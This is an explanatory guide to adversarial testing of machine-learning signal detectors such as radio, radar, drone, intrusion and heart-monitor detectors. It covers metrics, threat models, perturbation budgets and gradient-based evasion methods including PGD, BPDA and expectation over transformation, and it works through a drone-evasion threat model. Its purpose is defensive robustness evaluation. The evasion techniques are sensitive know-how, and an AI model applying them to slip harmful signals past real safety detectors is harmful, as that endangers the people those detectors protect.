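# How to test a safety-critical signal detector against adversarial attack

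## What an adversarial test of a signal detector measures

A safety-critical signal detector is a learned system that reads a measured signal and raises an alarm where a missed alarm can cause serious harm. The signal may come from a radio receiver, a radar, a microphone, a heart monitor or a network link. Engineers usually name such systems after what they detect, as with intrusion detectors or synthetic-voice detectors, rather than using this general term. An ordinary test runs recorded signals through the detector and counts the errors. An adversarial test adds an opponent who chooses or alters the harmful signals to avoid setting off the alarm.

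The opponent matters because ordinary testing only samples inputs at random, so it can miss rare failures that an attacker could find by searching for them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing methods, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

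### From sensor to alarm

A sensor converts a physical quantity into a series of numbers. Preprocessing then filters and rescales the series and often converts it into a spectrogram, an image of the signal's power at each frequency and time. A model maps the result to a score, and an alarm rule compares the score with a threshold. The detector consists of the preprocessing, model and alarm rule, but not the sensor.

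*Signal Adversarial Examples Generation for Signal Detection Network via White-Box Attack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a radio signal detector. Each recording holds 1,280,000 values. A Fourier transform over short stretches of the recording turns it into a grey-scale picture, and YOLOv5, an object-detection network, marks the time and frequency of each signal it finds. An attacker in the field can alter only the radio wave, but the model receives only the picture, so a tester has to specify the stage at which the attack is applied.

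A detector can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful signal whose score stays at or below the threshold, and a false alarm is a harmless signal whose score exceeds it. Lowering the threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms. The threshold in use is called the operating point. Testers state it by its false-positive rate, the share of harmless signals that raise an alarm, because people outside the laboratory can interpret "one false alarm per hundred harmless signals" but not "threshold 0.73".

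### Why accuracy hides misses

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless signals. The results below are invented.

| Situation | Harmful signals flagged | Harmful signals missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector switched off | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 99.01% |
| 1% false-positive rate, no attack | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | 98.96% |
| 1% false-positive rate, under attack | 380 | 620 | 1,000 | 98.40% |
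| 5% false-positive rate, no attack | 985 | 15 | 5,000 | 95.03% |
| 5% false-positive rate, under attack | 700 | 300 | 5,000 | 94.75% |

Accuracy is the share of all 101,000 signals that the detector classifies correctly. A detector that flags nothing has higher accuracy than one that catches 95% of the harmful signals. The attack raises the number of missed harmful signals from 50 to 620 but lowers accuracy by little more than half a percentage point, because the 99,000 correctly ignored harmless signals make up almost all of the total.

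The last row shows why a detection rate is almost meaningless without its false-positive rate, and why every result needs that rate to be fixed. The third and fifth rows use the same model, but the fifth has a lower threshold, which raises detection under attack from 38% to 70% and produces 4,000 more false alarms.

The same thing happens with real data. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) tested an Android malware classifier on two data sets. Both contained the same 10,000 harmless apps, but each had 1,000 malicious apps from a different app store. Accuracy was 99.4% on the first set and 98.0% on the second. The classifier caught 96.4% of the malware in the first set and 84.6% in the second, so it missed more than four times as many malicious apps in the second.

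A detector with a low false-positive rate can still produce many false alarms. If there is one harmful signal per hundred harmless ones, a detector that catches 99% of the harmful signals at a 1% false-positive rate produces 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones, as Arp and colleagues point out. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detectors in 2000, and according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field still lacks a clear idea of what counts as a low rate. A sensible operating point therefore depends on how many false alarms the people answering them can handle. The tester then sets the threshold using signals kept separate from the test set, because tuning it on the test data makes the detector look better than it is.

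### Adversarial perturbation and random noise

An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually small, that an attacker computes to push a signal's score across the threshold. It can look like noise on a plot, but its effect on the score is very different.

Li and colleagues tested their radio detector with random noise and with an adversarial perturbation of the same strength, 2% of the signal's size as measured in the spectrogram. The detector found 78.1% of the signals in clean recordings and 78.3% with random noise. It found only 53.4% under the adversarial perturbation, which was made by projected gradient descent, a method that takes repeated small steps in the direction that harms the detector most. The share of its detections that were correct also fell, from 81.1% to 50.7%. A stricter detection threshold would normally have raised that share, so the additional misses can't be explained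 as the effect of a stricter threshold.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a steeper fall in accuracy in a system that recognises radio transmitters by tiny flaws in their hardware. A perturbation with a thousandth of the signal's power cut accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%, while random noise of equal power had hardly any effect. They added the perturbation directly to the classifier's preprocessed input, which they describe as a worst case. The attack is harder when the perturbation has to be transmitted over the air.

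The explanation is geometric, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked it out. Take the simplest detector, whose score for a signal x of d numbers is s(x) = w·x + b, with threshold t. The shortest route from a flagged signal to the threshold runs straight against the weights w, and its length is

r = (s(x) − t) / ‖w‖.

A random direction is nearly at right angles to w when d is large, so only about 1/√d of each random step lies along w. The many small changes in random noise mostly cancel, whereas the attacker's all add up. Noise must therefore be about √d times as large as the best perturbation to reach the threshold. For a signal of 10,000 numbers, that is 100 times the amplitude and 10,000 times the power.

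Fawzi and colleagues prove the relation, up to constant factors and with high probability, for linear classifiers and for nonlinear ones whose decision boundary curves gently enough. They also show that the factor is √(d/m) for an attacker who can search only m randomly chosen directions out of d. If the attacker can search one direction in a hundred, the factor falls to ten, so even very limited control can let an attacker do far better than noise.

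Good performance in noise is thus poor evidence of good performance under attack. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals* (Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler, 2024) compares four networks that identify radio protocols. The best reached 97% accuracy in ordinary noise, against about 91% for the other three, but became the least accurate once the adversarial perturbations grew beyond a modest size. A test needs a control run with random noise of the same power as the attack, and steady background noise throughout. *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (2025) describes a test that keeps the signal-to-noise ratio fixed while varying the strength of the attack, so any loss of accuracy comes from the attack.

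### The budget and the two rates

The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make to a signal, by a stated measure. Two common measures are the largest change to any single sample and the total energy of the change. Radio researchers often use the ratio of perturbation power to signal power in decibels, where −20 dB means the perturbation has a hundredth of the signal's power and −30 dB means a thousandth.

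A perturbation budget is hard to interpret without its unit and reference point. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a perturbation 10 dB weaker than the signal corresponded to a per-sample limit of 0.25 in one data set and 0.002 in the other, because the recordings had different amplitudes. The size of a perturbation also depends on where it is measured. Li and colleagues set a 2% budget in the spectrogram, which became an average change of 9.7% in the waveform. Converting a clean signal to a spectrogram and back was enough to change it by 4.7%.

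Once the budget and the operating point are fixed, two rates describe the result. The detection rate under attack is the share of harmful signals that the detector still flags at the operating point after the attacker has modified or generated them. The attack success rate is the share of attacked signals, among those the detector caught before the attack, that escape the alarm. At the 1% operating point in the table, the detector caught 950 signals before the attack and 380 after it. So 570 escaped, which makes the attack success rate 570/950, or 60%, and the detection rate under attack 38%. The two are linked:

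detection rate under attack = detection rate before attack × (1 − attack success rate)

or 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The formula assumes that the attacker leaves alone any signal the detector already misses. If the tester perturbs those too and some of them start to raise alarms, the detection rate comes out higher. At the 5% operating point the same sum gives a success rate of 29%, another reminder that neither rate means anything apart from its threshold.

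Published success rates do not all use this denominator. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original input must be correctly classified, and Ma and colleagues divide by all test signals. By that measure, an attack that changed nothing would have scored 2.4%, the classifier's ordinary error rate. Against a detector that already misses 40% of harmful signals, it would score 40%.

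The success rate is useful for comparing attacks, but the detection rate matters more for judging safety because it includes signals the detector misses even without an attack. Only the detection rate applies to a wholly synthetic signal, which has no earlier version that the detector could have caught.

### Four families of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks on machine-learning systems partly by what the attacker knows and can do. Four families of attack matter for testing a signal detector.

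In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the detector, including its parameters, and can compute which change to the signal lowers the score fastest. Few outsiders have this knowledge, but testers assume it to see how the detector performs in the worst case.

An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without access to the target detector. The attacker trains or obtains a substitute model, called a surrogate, computes the attack on it, and then tries the result on the real detector. Zhang and colleagues found that such attacks were generally weaker when the surrogate was less like the target, but still did more damage than noise of equal power.

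In a query attack, the attacker submits signals to the target detector and uses each response to revise the next signal. The response may be a score or only whether the signal raised an alarm. A submission that raises an alarm is a flagged query, and it may expose the attacker or get them blocked.

Generator attacks use a trained generative model to produce perturbations or whole synthetic signals. The attacker may know a great deal about the detector or nothing. Once the model is trained, each new attack takes little computation. NIST records that people made more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face-verification service ID.me in the second half of 2020, using deepfakes, masks and pictures of other people, among other means.

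Any of these can be an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular detector and its defences. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, because existing attacks with default settings were tuned against older defences.

A separate problem is the zero-day category, a kind of attack absent from the detector's training and tuning data. If a voice detector has learned from recordings replayed through ten loudspeakers, a recording replayed through an eleventh is a new variant of a known kind of attack. If the training and tuning data contained no computer-generated speech, such speech is a zero-day category, and it may evade the detector even if nobody has tried to fool the model.

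### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack proves that the detector has a weakness, but a detector that withstands one attack may still fail against another. The worst-case detection rate is the share of harmful signals whose scores would stay above the threshold under any attack within the budget. A real attack may not find the lowest score an attacker could reach for each signal, so the measured detection rate is an upper limit on the worst-case rate for the signals in the test. Further attacks can lower the measured rate but never raise it, provided the tester counts a signal as detected only if the detector flags it under every attack.

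An adaptive attack can succeed far more often than a standard one. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports on an image classifier with a newly proposed defence. AutoAttack, a standard suite, succeeded 52% of the time, while an adaptive attack that needed no new techniques succeeded more than 85% of the time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes adaptive attacks on thirteen published defences, developed through a close reading of each defence's paper and source code.

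A tester can at least check that an attack is not too weak to be informative. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering the defended model so that it is certainly vulnerable, then running the same attack on it. If the attack fails on the altered model too, its failure on the original is not evidence of robustness.

Successful attacks need checking too, because attack code has bugs. The evaluation of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence recommends saving the attacked inputs to disk and using a second, independent program to run them through the original defence. Even a confirmed success does not show that real attackers would use the same method. NIST describes a study of 4,600 web-page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping,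 masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

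## Writing the threat model and choosing the attacks

A threat model is a written description of the attacker that a detector has to withstand. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. To refute such a claim, an attack must stay within the threat model. If a developer claims robustness to perturbations up to a certain energy, an attack that uses more energy may reveal a useful weakness, but it does not refute the claim.

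Six decisions define the threat model for a signal detector: the attacker's aim, where they can act, what they can change, what they know, what responses they see, and what they lose if they fail.

### What the attacker wants

Most attackers want to prevent an alarm, but others want to cause so many false alarms that the operators can't keep up. *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for intrusion detectors in industrial plants, includes both aims and calls the second one alert fatigue.

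An attack that floods operators with false alarms needs its own test, because the attacker alters harmless signals to raise their scores. Suppose a detector receives 10,000 harmless signals a day and has a 1% false-positive rate, so it raises 100 false alarms, and its operators can check 200 alarms a day. If an attacker alters another 200 harmless signals and half of them raise alarms, the operators have no capacity left. The detector still flags harmful signals as often as before, but those alarms may go unchecked. The tester should therefore report the false-positive rate under attack and compare the resulting number of alarms with the number the operators can check.

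### Where the attacker can act

Few attackers can reach every point between a signal's source and the model. Ghosh and colleagues assume an attacker on the link between a plant's sensors and its controllers, who can falsify temperature or vibration readings but can't alter the commands to pumps and motors. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker controls one device on a car's internal network, the CAN bus. The network has no encryption or authentication, so that device can read every message and send forged ones.

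The tester should insert the attack at the earliest point the attacker could reach and run everything after it exactly as in the deployed detector. Radio studies have often inserted the attack too late. According to *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), most earlier work optimised perturbations on digital data such as spectrogram pixels, which a drone operator cannot alter directly. The study instead optimised the samples that a radio transmits, and tested them both digitally and physically.

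### Changing features and changing the signal

Many detectors compute features from a signal, such as average packet size or the power in a frequency band, and score only those features. An attacker can search for feature values that give a low score, but there may be no real signal with those values. NIST credits Pierazzi and colleagues (2020) with formalizing the distinction between feature space (the numbers the model receives) and problem space (the real objects). They also built working adversarial examples in problem space for Android malware.

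*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, accepts attacks on features only if the attacker can make the changes in a real object. For a signal, the tester finds a promising change in the features, builds a signal whose features are as close as possible to the changed ones, runs it through the whole detector, and judges the attack only by the final score. The signal often doesn't match the intended features. For instance, the time windows behind a spectrogram usually overlap, so neighbouring columns share samples and an altered spectrogram may not match any waveform exactly.

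Li and colleagues used this approach on their radio detector. They split the spectrogram into amplitude and phase, attacked the amplitude, kept the original phase and converted the result back into a waveform.

### Stating the budget in physical units

If the signal has power P and the perturbation has power Q, the signal-to-perturbation ratio in decibels is

D = 10 log₁₀(P / Q).

A perturbation D dB below the signal has 10^(−D/10) times the signal's power and 10^(−D/20) times its root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude. If the perturbation and signal last equally long, their energy ratio equals their power ratio.

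| Signal-to-perturbation ratio | Perturbation power | Perturbation amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 10% of the signal's | 31.6% of the signal's |
| 15.2 dB | 3% | 17.3% |
| 20 dB | 1% | 10% |
| 30 dB | 0.1% | 3.2% |

A "10% perturbation" could therefore mean 10 dB or 20 dB, a tenfold difference in power. Some papers invert the ratio, so 20 dB becomes −20 dB.

Such figures can easily mislead, as the study by Li and colleagues shows. Its abstract gives a perturbation energy limit of 3%, but the limit they set was 2% in the spectrogram. The resulting change in the waveform averaged 9.7% of the amplitude and reached 17.5% at most. Squaring those figures gives about 1% and 3% of the energy, or 20 dB and 15 dB below the signal, so the abstract's 3% is the largest change that resulted. A simpler gradient attack they tried under the same 2% limit changed the waveform by up to 24.6% of the amplitude,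 or 6% of the energy.

The abstract also reports a 28.1% fall in mean average precision, a combined measure of how well the detector finds and labels signals. The score fell by 28.1 percentage points, from 0.815 to 0.534, which is a relative fall of just over a third.

A perturbation size given as a ratio should also be given in the sensor's own unit. If a heart trace has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.2 millivolts, a perturbation with 3% of its power has a root-mean-square amplitude of about 0.035 millivolts. An engineer can compare that with the monitor's electrical noise, or with what an attacker's equipment could inject.

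Limits on the change to each sample also need converting to a power ratio. Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, attack a network that recognises types of radar jamming. They scale each signal to run from −1 to 1 and let the attacker change any sample by at most 0.05. A perturbation that changes every sample by 0.05 has a power of 0.0025. This is 0.5% of the power of a continuous sine wave that fills the scale, which puts the signal 23 dB above the perturbation. If the wave is present for only a tenth of the recording, the same perturbation has 5% of the signal's power, averaged over the whole recording, and the signal is only 13 dB above it.

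Xing and colleagues say their limit respects the range of the transmitter's converter and hides the perturbation in clutter and in quantisation noise, the rounding error of digital conversion. An eight-bit converter on this scale has steps of about 0.008, so a change of 0.05 spans about six steps. That is well above the rounding error, so only the clutter could hide it. A tester can do this kind of check in a minute if the budget is given with its units.

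For radio and sound, the threat model must also specify where the ratio applies. When one transmitter sends both the harmful signal and the perturbation, distance weakens both equally and the ratio stays the same. When separate transmitters send them, the ratio depends on how far each is from the receiver, because in open space received power falls with the square of the distance. To arrive 15 dB below a 100-milliwatt signal, a perturbation needs about 3 milliwatts if sent from the same distance as the signal, but only about 0.03 milliwatts if sent from a tenth of that distance.

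### Keeping the attack physically possible

A perturbation within its energy budget can still be impossible, so the first check is whether the hardware can produce the altered values. A car's network packets hold whole numbers of fixed length, so Longari and colleagues clip each altered value to its valid range and round it after every step of the search. Rounding only at the end could undo an attack that depends on fractions.

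The values also have to agree with one another. Ghosh and colleagues require the attack to preserve the relations that the plant's control logic creates. For example, if more water flows into a tank, the level should rise. Similarly, a network flow with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes must have an average packet size of 500 bytes.

An attack must also be consistent over time. Many detectors read a signal in overlapping windows, so one sensor reading may appear in several of them. An attack computed separately for each window can give the same reading different values, which no attacker could send. Ghosh and colleagues therefore keep altered readings consistent from window to window, and note that earlier industrial studies often ignored the problem. In the car study, most windows contain both forged and genuine packets, and Longari and colleagues alter only the forged ones.

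A transmitted perturbation must also still work when it reaches the receiver. Xing and colleagues compute perturbations that work on average over random delays, phase rotations and noise, a method known as expectation over transformation. A perturbation that works only at one exact alignment with the receiver does poorly on this average.

Finally, the altered signal must still do harm. If an attacker has to change a forged speed reading until it almost equals the true speed, it doesn't matter that the detector misses it. Longari and colleagues therefore compare the shapes of the original and altered vehicle signals. Xing and colleagues pass the altered jamming through a matched filter, the stage at which a radar compresses an echo into a sharp peak. The false target's peak lost no height, and the background noise rose by less than the radar's false-alarm control tolerates. They ran these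 tests in simulation because real military radar data are classified.

These constraints make attacks harder but still possible. With full knowledge of the detector, Longari and colleagues cut detection performance by up to 60%. An attacker with the training data but not the model cut it by up to 39%, and one with only similar data cut it by up to 43%. In the last two cases, the perturbation sometimes made the attack easier to detect, so a tester should include the unaltered attack in the comparison. In the radar study, perturbations computed on one network fooled a different one 67% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the best earlier method.

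### What the attacker knows and sees

The current (March 2025) edition of NIST's taxonomy defines two levels of attacker knowledge besides white-box. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, and may know the architecture but not the parameters, or may have similar data and know which features the detector computes.

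"Black-box" alone is too vague for a threat model. Ghosh and colleagues use it for an attacker who can see whether an alarm goes off but must work out the detector's window length. In the car study, the black-box attacker learns from a similar vehicle's data and gets no responses from the target. Xing and colleagues give their attacker the signal format and feature scheme, but no access to the target's internals. A tester should list the preprocessing, architecture, parameters, training data, threshold and defences, and mark each as known or unknown to the attacker.

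The detector responses an attacker can observe belong in a separate entry from the attacker's knowledge, because NIST treats the ability to submit queries as a capability. Its taxonomy separates score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence values, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. Outside the laboratory, the response may be indirect, such as a gate that stays shut or a guard who arrives ten minutes later. An attacker who can buy the same detector can study its responses without risking an alarm at the real site.

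Finally, the threat model should specify how many attempts the attacker gets and what happens after an alarm. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attacker can continue after an alarm, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. If the first alarm ends the attack, the chance stays at 5%.

An invented threat model for a radio drone detector at an airfield could look like this:

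| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Fly a drone past the detector without an alarm |
| Point of action | The drone's own radio transmitter |
| Permitted change | An added waveform at least 15 dB weaker than the drone's signal; the control link must still work |
| Knowledge | Preprocessing and type of model known; parameters, training data, threshold and defences unknown |
| Responses | Only whether guards react, after several minutes |
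| Cost of failure | Loss of the drone; at most three attempts |

### Choosing the attack families

The threat model's entries for knowledge and responses largely determine which attacks to run. A tester who leaves out a family of attacks should give a reason that others can check.

| Access and feedback | Attacks to run | What justifies leaving them out |
|---|---|---|
| The tester can obtain the detector's parameters | White-box attack | The tester cannot obtain them, for instance because the vendor sells a sealed product; the results then include no worst-case figure |
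| The attacker can get similar data or a similar model | Transfer attack | No recording, product or published model is close enough to train or serve as a surrogate |
| The attacker sees scores | Query attack that uses scores | The detector reveals no scores through its interface, logs or error messages |
| The attacker sees only alarms or their consequences | Query attack that uses decisions | Responses are invisible to outsiders, or measured blocking stops the attacker before the search makes progress |
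| The attacker can train or obtain a generative model for this kind of signal | Generator attack | No available model produces signals that are physically possible and still do harm |
| The attacker has no knowledge and sees no responses | Simple changes such as noise, filtering, cropping or replay | Nothing; these tests are cheap and any attacker can try them |

The first row depends on what the tester has, and the other rows depend on what the attacker has. A white-box test measures the worst case, so the tester doesn't have to explain how an outsider would steal the parameters.

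For the other rows, *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) suggests useful questions. What does the attacker need before the attack can start? If the attacker could get it, would that point to a larger security failure, such as weak passwords or a data leak? Do existing measures already deal with that failure?

Eykholt and colleagues apply these questions to a published attack on a system that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker was assumed to be a doctor or nurse who knew the model fully and knew either all or part of the access log. With the whole log, all the extra requests made as cover escaped detection, but with part of it only 25% did. Even 30% of a week's log is about 24,700 requests, but they estimate that a doctor would see about 140. Anyone with enough technical access to see the rest could probably bypass the detector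 entirely.

In the airfield example, the tester could leave out query attacks because three slow responses can't guide a search, unless outsiders can buy the same detector and query their own copy. The tester would still include transfer attacks, since anyone can record the same model of drone and train a surrogate on the recordings.

### The dispute over white-box tests

Researchers disagree about how much weight a white-box test deserves. Carlini and colleagues want testers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. They allow a detector to have small secrets if the owner can easily replace them and nobody can work them out from the detector's responses. Fresh random numbers for every input qualify, but a fixed random offset added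 to the model's output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

By the same standard, a detector's parameters are a poor secret to rely on, because replacing them usually means retraining and an attacker may not need them. Ma and colleagues used a surrogate model to attack one of their transmitter-recognition networks, assuming the attacker knew neither the target's model nor its training data. A perturbation with a thousandth of the signal's power succeeded 88.2% of the time, but the attack was easier because the surrogate's data came from the same group of devices as the target's.

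The opposing case is that real attackers rely on simple tactics, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A white-box attacker uses a gradient to calculate which change lowers the score fastest. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who used one. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients, it isn't designed for them to query, and its features constrain one another tightly. Blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model, are therefore the more practical threat.

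Eykholt and colleagues add that worst-case tests isolate the model from the system around it. Such tests can make a defence look worthless even if it would stop a real attacker early, for example by detecting a burst of strange queries.

The evidence about real attackers is incomplete because investigators mostly see attacks that leave traces. For example, the evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues includes 100 phishing images that attackers had cropped or blurred, but these came from pages that a detector had marked as uncertain. An optimised image that fooled the detector completely would not have been in that sample.

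An attacker also doesn't need gradients to optimise. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not compute them, but suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best one at each step. This is slower and requires a way to score the attempts, so the objection about access still holds where outsiders get no responses from the detector and have no good surrogate.

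The two kinds of test support different claims. If a white-box attack leaves a detection rate of 38%, the tester can say that a fully informed attacker with the same budget could get at least 62% of these harmful signals past the detector. The figure doesn't predict how many signals real attackers will get through. A high detection rate in a white-box test would also apply to less informed attackers with the same budget, but only if the attack was strong enough to find the detector's failures.

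A test with limited access can measure how often the detector catches attackers who have particular tools, information and numbers of attempts, but not how often it would catch someone who has obtained its parameters.

The owner of a safety-critical detector usually has its parameters, so the white-box test is worth running even if real attackers may not have them. Tests that give the attacker less access are worth running too, and each result should be reported with its threat model. If the detector catches 38% of harmful signals under white-box attack and 80% under transfer attack, up to 42 percentage points of its detection rate depend on keeping the parameters secret. The owner then has to protect the parameters or retrain the detector until the gap narrows.

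## White-box attacks: testing with full knowledge of the detector

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the detector's parameters to calculate how each sample in a signal affects the score. For a neural network, software does this by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the score back to the input. This gives the gradient ∇s(x), a list with one entry for each sample. An entry of 3 means that a tiny increase in that sample raises the score by three times as much. To lower the score, the attacker decreases samples with positive entries and increases those with negative entries.

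### Projected gradient descent

The gradient is accurate only near the current signal, so a strong attack takes many small steps and recomputes it after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Li and colleagues used on their radio detector, works this way. If the detector raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds t, the attack looks for a perturbation δ that makes s(x + δ) as low as possible while δ stays within the budget ε. Each step is

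x_(k+1) = Π(x_k − α·g_k),

where α is the step size, g_k is the direction and Π is the projection, which returns the signal to the permitted range.

The direction g_k and the projection Π depend on the budget. If the budget limits the change to each sample, g_k is the sign of each gradient entry, and Π clips every sample to within ε of its original value. If the budget limits the energy, g_k is the gradient divided by its length, and Π multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖ whenever ‖δ‖ exceeds ε. The projection should also enforce the other conditions for a valid input, as in the version that *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes.

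An attack's loss is the quantity it optimises. Many attacks on image classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. This loss works badly against a very confident detector because most detectors turn a raw score into a probability through a curve that flattens near 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, a raw score above about 17 becomes a probability of exactly 1, so the gradient is zero and the attack doesn't change the input.

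*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes an image classifier with this problem. Its accuracy was 81.3% without an attack and 79.7% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, but a set of four attacks cut it to 40.2%. Dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made the gradients useful again. For a detector, the simplest remedy is to use the raw score as the attack's loss.

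The strength of an attack also depends on its step size. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps improved the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and continues from the best signal so far. It beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 to 37 of 43 image models, depending on the loss function.

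A search can get stuck on a weak attack, so testers repeat it from several random starting points within the budget. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who made PGD a standard test, found that many random starts reached similar results, according to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023). If restarts on a detector produce very different scores, the tester needs to run more.

A tester who wants to count misses at one threshold, t, can stop the attack as soon as the score falls to t, but one who wants to find the lowest score should continue until doubling the steps and restarts no longer changes the result. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used between 100 and 10,000 steps for this reason. In either case, the attack should keep the lowest-scoring signal it has visited, which may not be the last one.

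### Two steps on a two-number signal

Take an invented detector that reads two numbers and computes

s(x) = x₁² + x₁x₂ + 30,

with an alarm above 20. Its gradient is (2x₁ + x₂, x₁). The harmful signal is (3, 10), the attacker may change each number by at most 6, and the step size is 4.

| Step | Signal | Score | Alarm | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 10) | 69 | Yes | (16, 3) |
| 1 | (−1, 6) | 25 | Yes | (4, −1) |
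| 2 | (−3, 10) | 9 | No | (4, −3) |

Both gradient entries are positive at the start, so the attack subtracts 4 from each number. At the new signal, the second gradient entry is negative, so the attack subtracts 4 from the first number and adds 4 to the second, which gives (−5, 10). But −5 is 8 below the original value of 3, so the projection moves it back to −3. The score is now 9, and the detector misses the signal.

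A single step using the whole budget would have reached (−3, 4), where the score is 27 and the alarm still sounds. It would have moved the second number the wrong way, because the gradient at the starting point gives the wrong direction for a step that large. Two more PGD steps reach (−3, 16), where the score is −9, the lowest possible within the budget.

### From one budget to a curve

PGD is a fixed-budget attack: the tester sets ε and the attack lowers the score as far as it can. A minimum-norm attack fixes the threshold instead and looks for the smallest perturbation that avoids an alarm. One way to do this is to minimise

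s(x + δ) + λ‖δ‖,

where λ sets the price of a larger perturbation. If λ is too high, the perturbation stays small and the alarm still sounds. If it is too low, the signal escapes with a larger change than necessary. A binary search over λ finds the smallest successful change. Other minimum-norm attacks shrink the permitted size after each success and enlarge it after each failure.

The smallest changes found for a set of signals give the robustness-perturbation curve. If d(x) is the smallest perturbation that lets signal x escape, the curve for a detector is

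D(ε) = share of harmful signals with d(x) > ε.

A single curve can show the detection rate under attack for every perturbation budget. Suppose an attack on five heart traces records the smallest perturbation it finds that makes the detector miss each one, and the results are 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 millivolts, where 0 means the detector missed the trace without any attack. The detection rate is 80% with no perturbation, 40% with a budget of 1 millivolt and zero with a budget of 4. Like any measured detection rate, the curve is only an upper limit on the worst-case rate.

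A minimum-norm attack gives results for every budget, but only at one operating point. If a fixed-budget attack continues to the lowest score it can reach, the tester can compare the saved scores with any threshold, though only for that budget. A tester who hasn't settled the threshold should therefore run fixed-budget attacks at several budgets.

### Attacking the whole pipeline

An input crafted to fool the model alone can fail against the full detector. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* therefore recommends attacking all of the detector's components together where possible, especially the preprocessing.

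A spectrogram poses little difficulty, because its power values have an exact gradient. For one time frame and one frequency ω, the Fourier transform gives

X = Σ wₙxₙe^(−iωn),

where wₙ is the weight that the window gives to sample n. The power is |X|², and its slope with respect to sample n is

2wₙ·Re(X̄e^(−iωn)),

where X̄ is the complex conjugate of X. If a sample lies in several overlapping windows, the attack adds up their contributions. It therefore changes the waveform directly and gives each sample a single value. This avoids the error that Li and colleagues incurred when they converted an altered spectrogram back into a waveform.

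Many detectors then take the logarithm of the power. The slope of log P is 1/P, which is very large in nearly silent parts of the spectrogram, so those parts can dominate the gradient. Adding a small constant to P when computing the gradient limits this effect. The score should still come from the unaltered detector.

#### Steps without a useful gradient

An analogue-to-digital converter rounds each sample to the nearest level. A tiny change in the input usually leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real rounding step to compute the score, but uses the slope of a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. For rounding or light noise removal, where the output is close to the input, the substitute can have a slope of 1. For a gate that silences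 weak frames, the substitute can be a steep ramp in place of the on-off switch.

Athalye and colleagues tested BPDA on an image classifier that converts the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, a form of quantisation. An attack by the classifier's developers left its accuracy at 50%, and BPDA cut it to zero with the same budget. Athalye and colleagues also warn against using the substitute when computing the score, because doing so made some attacks far weaker and others ineffective.

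#### Random delays and channels

For effects that the attacker can't predict, such as delays and echoes, the attack can use expectation over transformation, as Xing and colleagues did for radar. It lowers the average score over many random versions of these effects:

(1/n) Σ s(Tᵢ(x + δ)),

where each Tᵢ is one random combination of delay, channel and noise. The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients. The method also works when the detector itself contains random steps.

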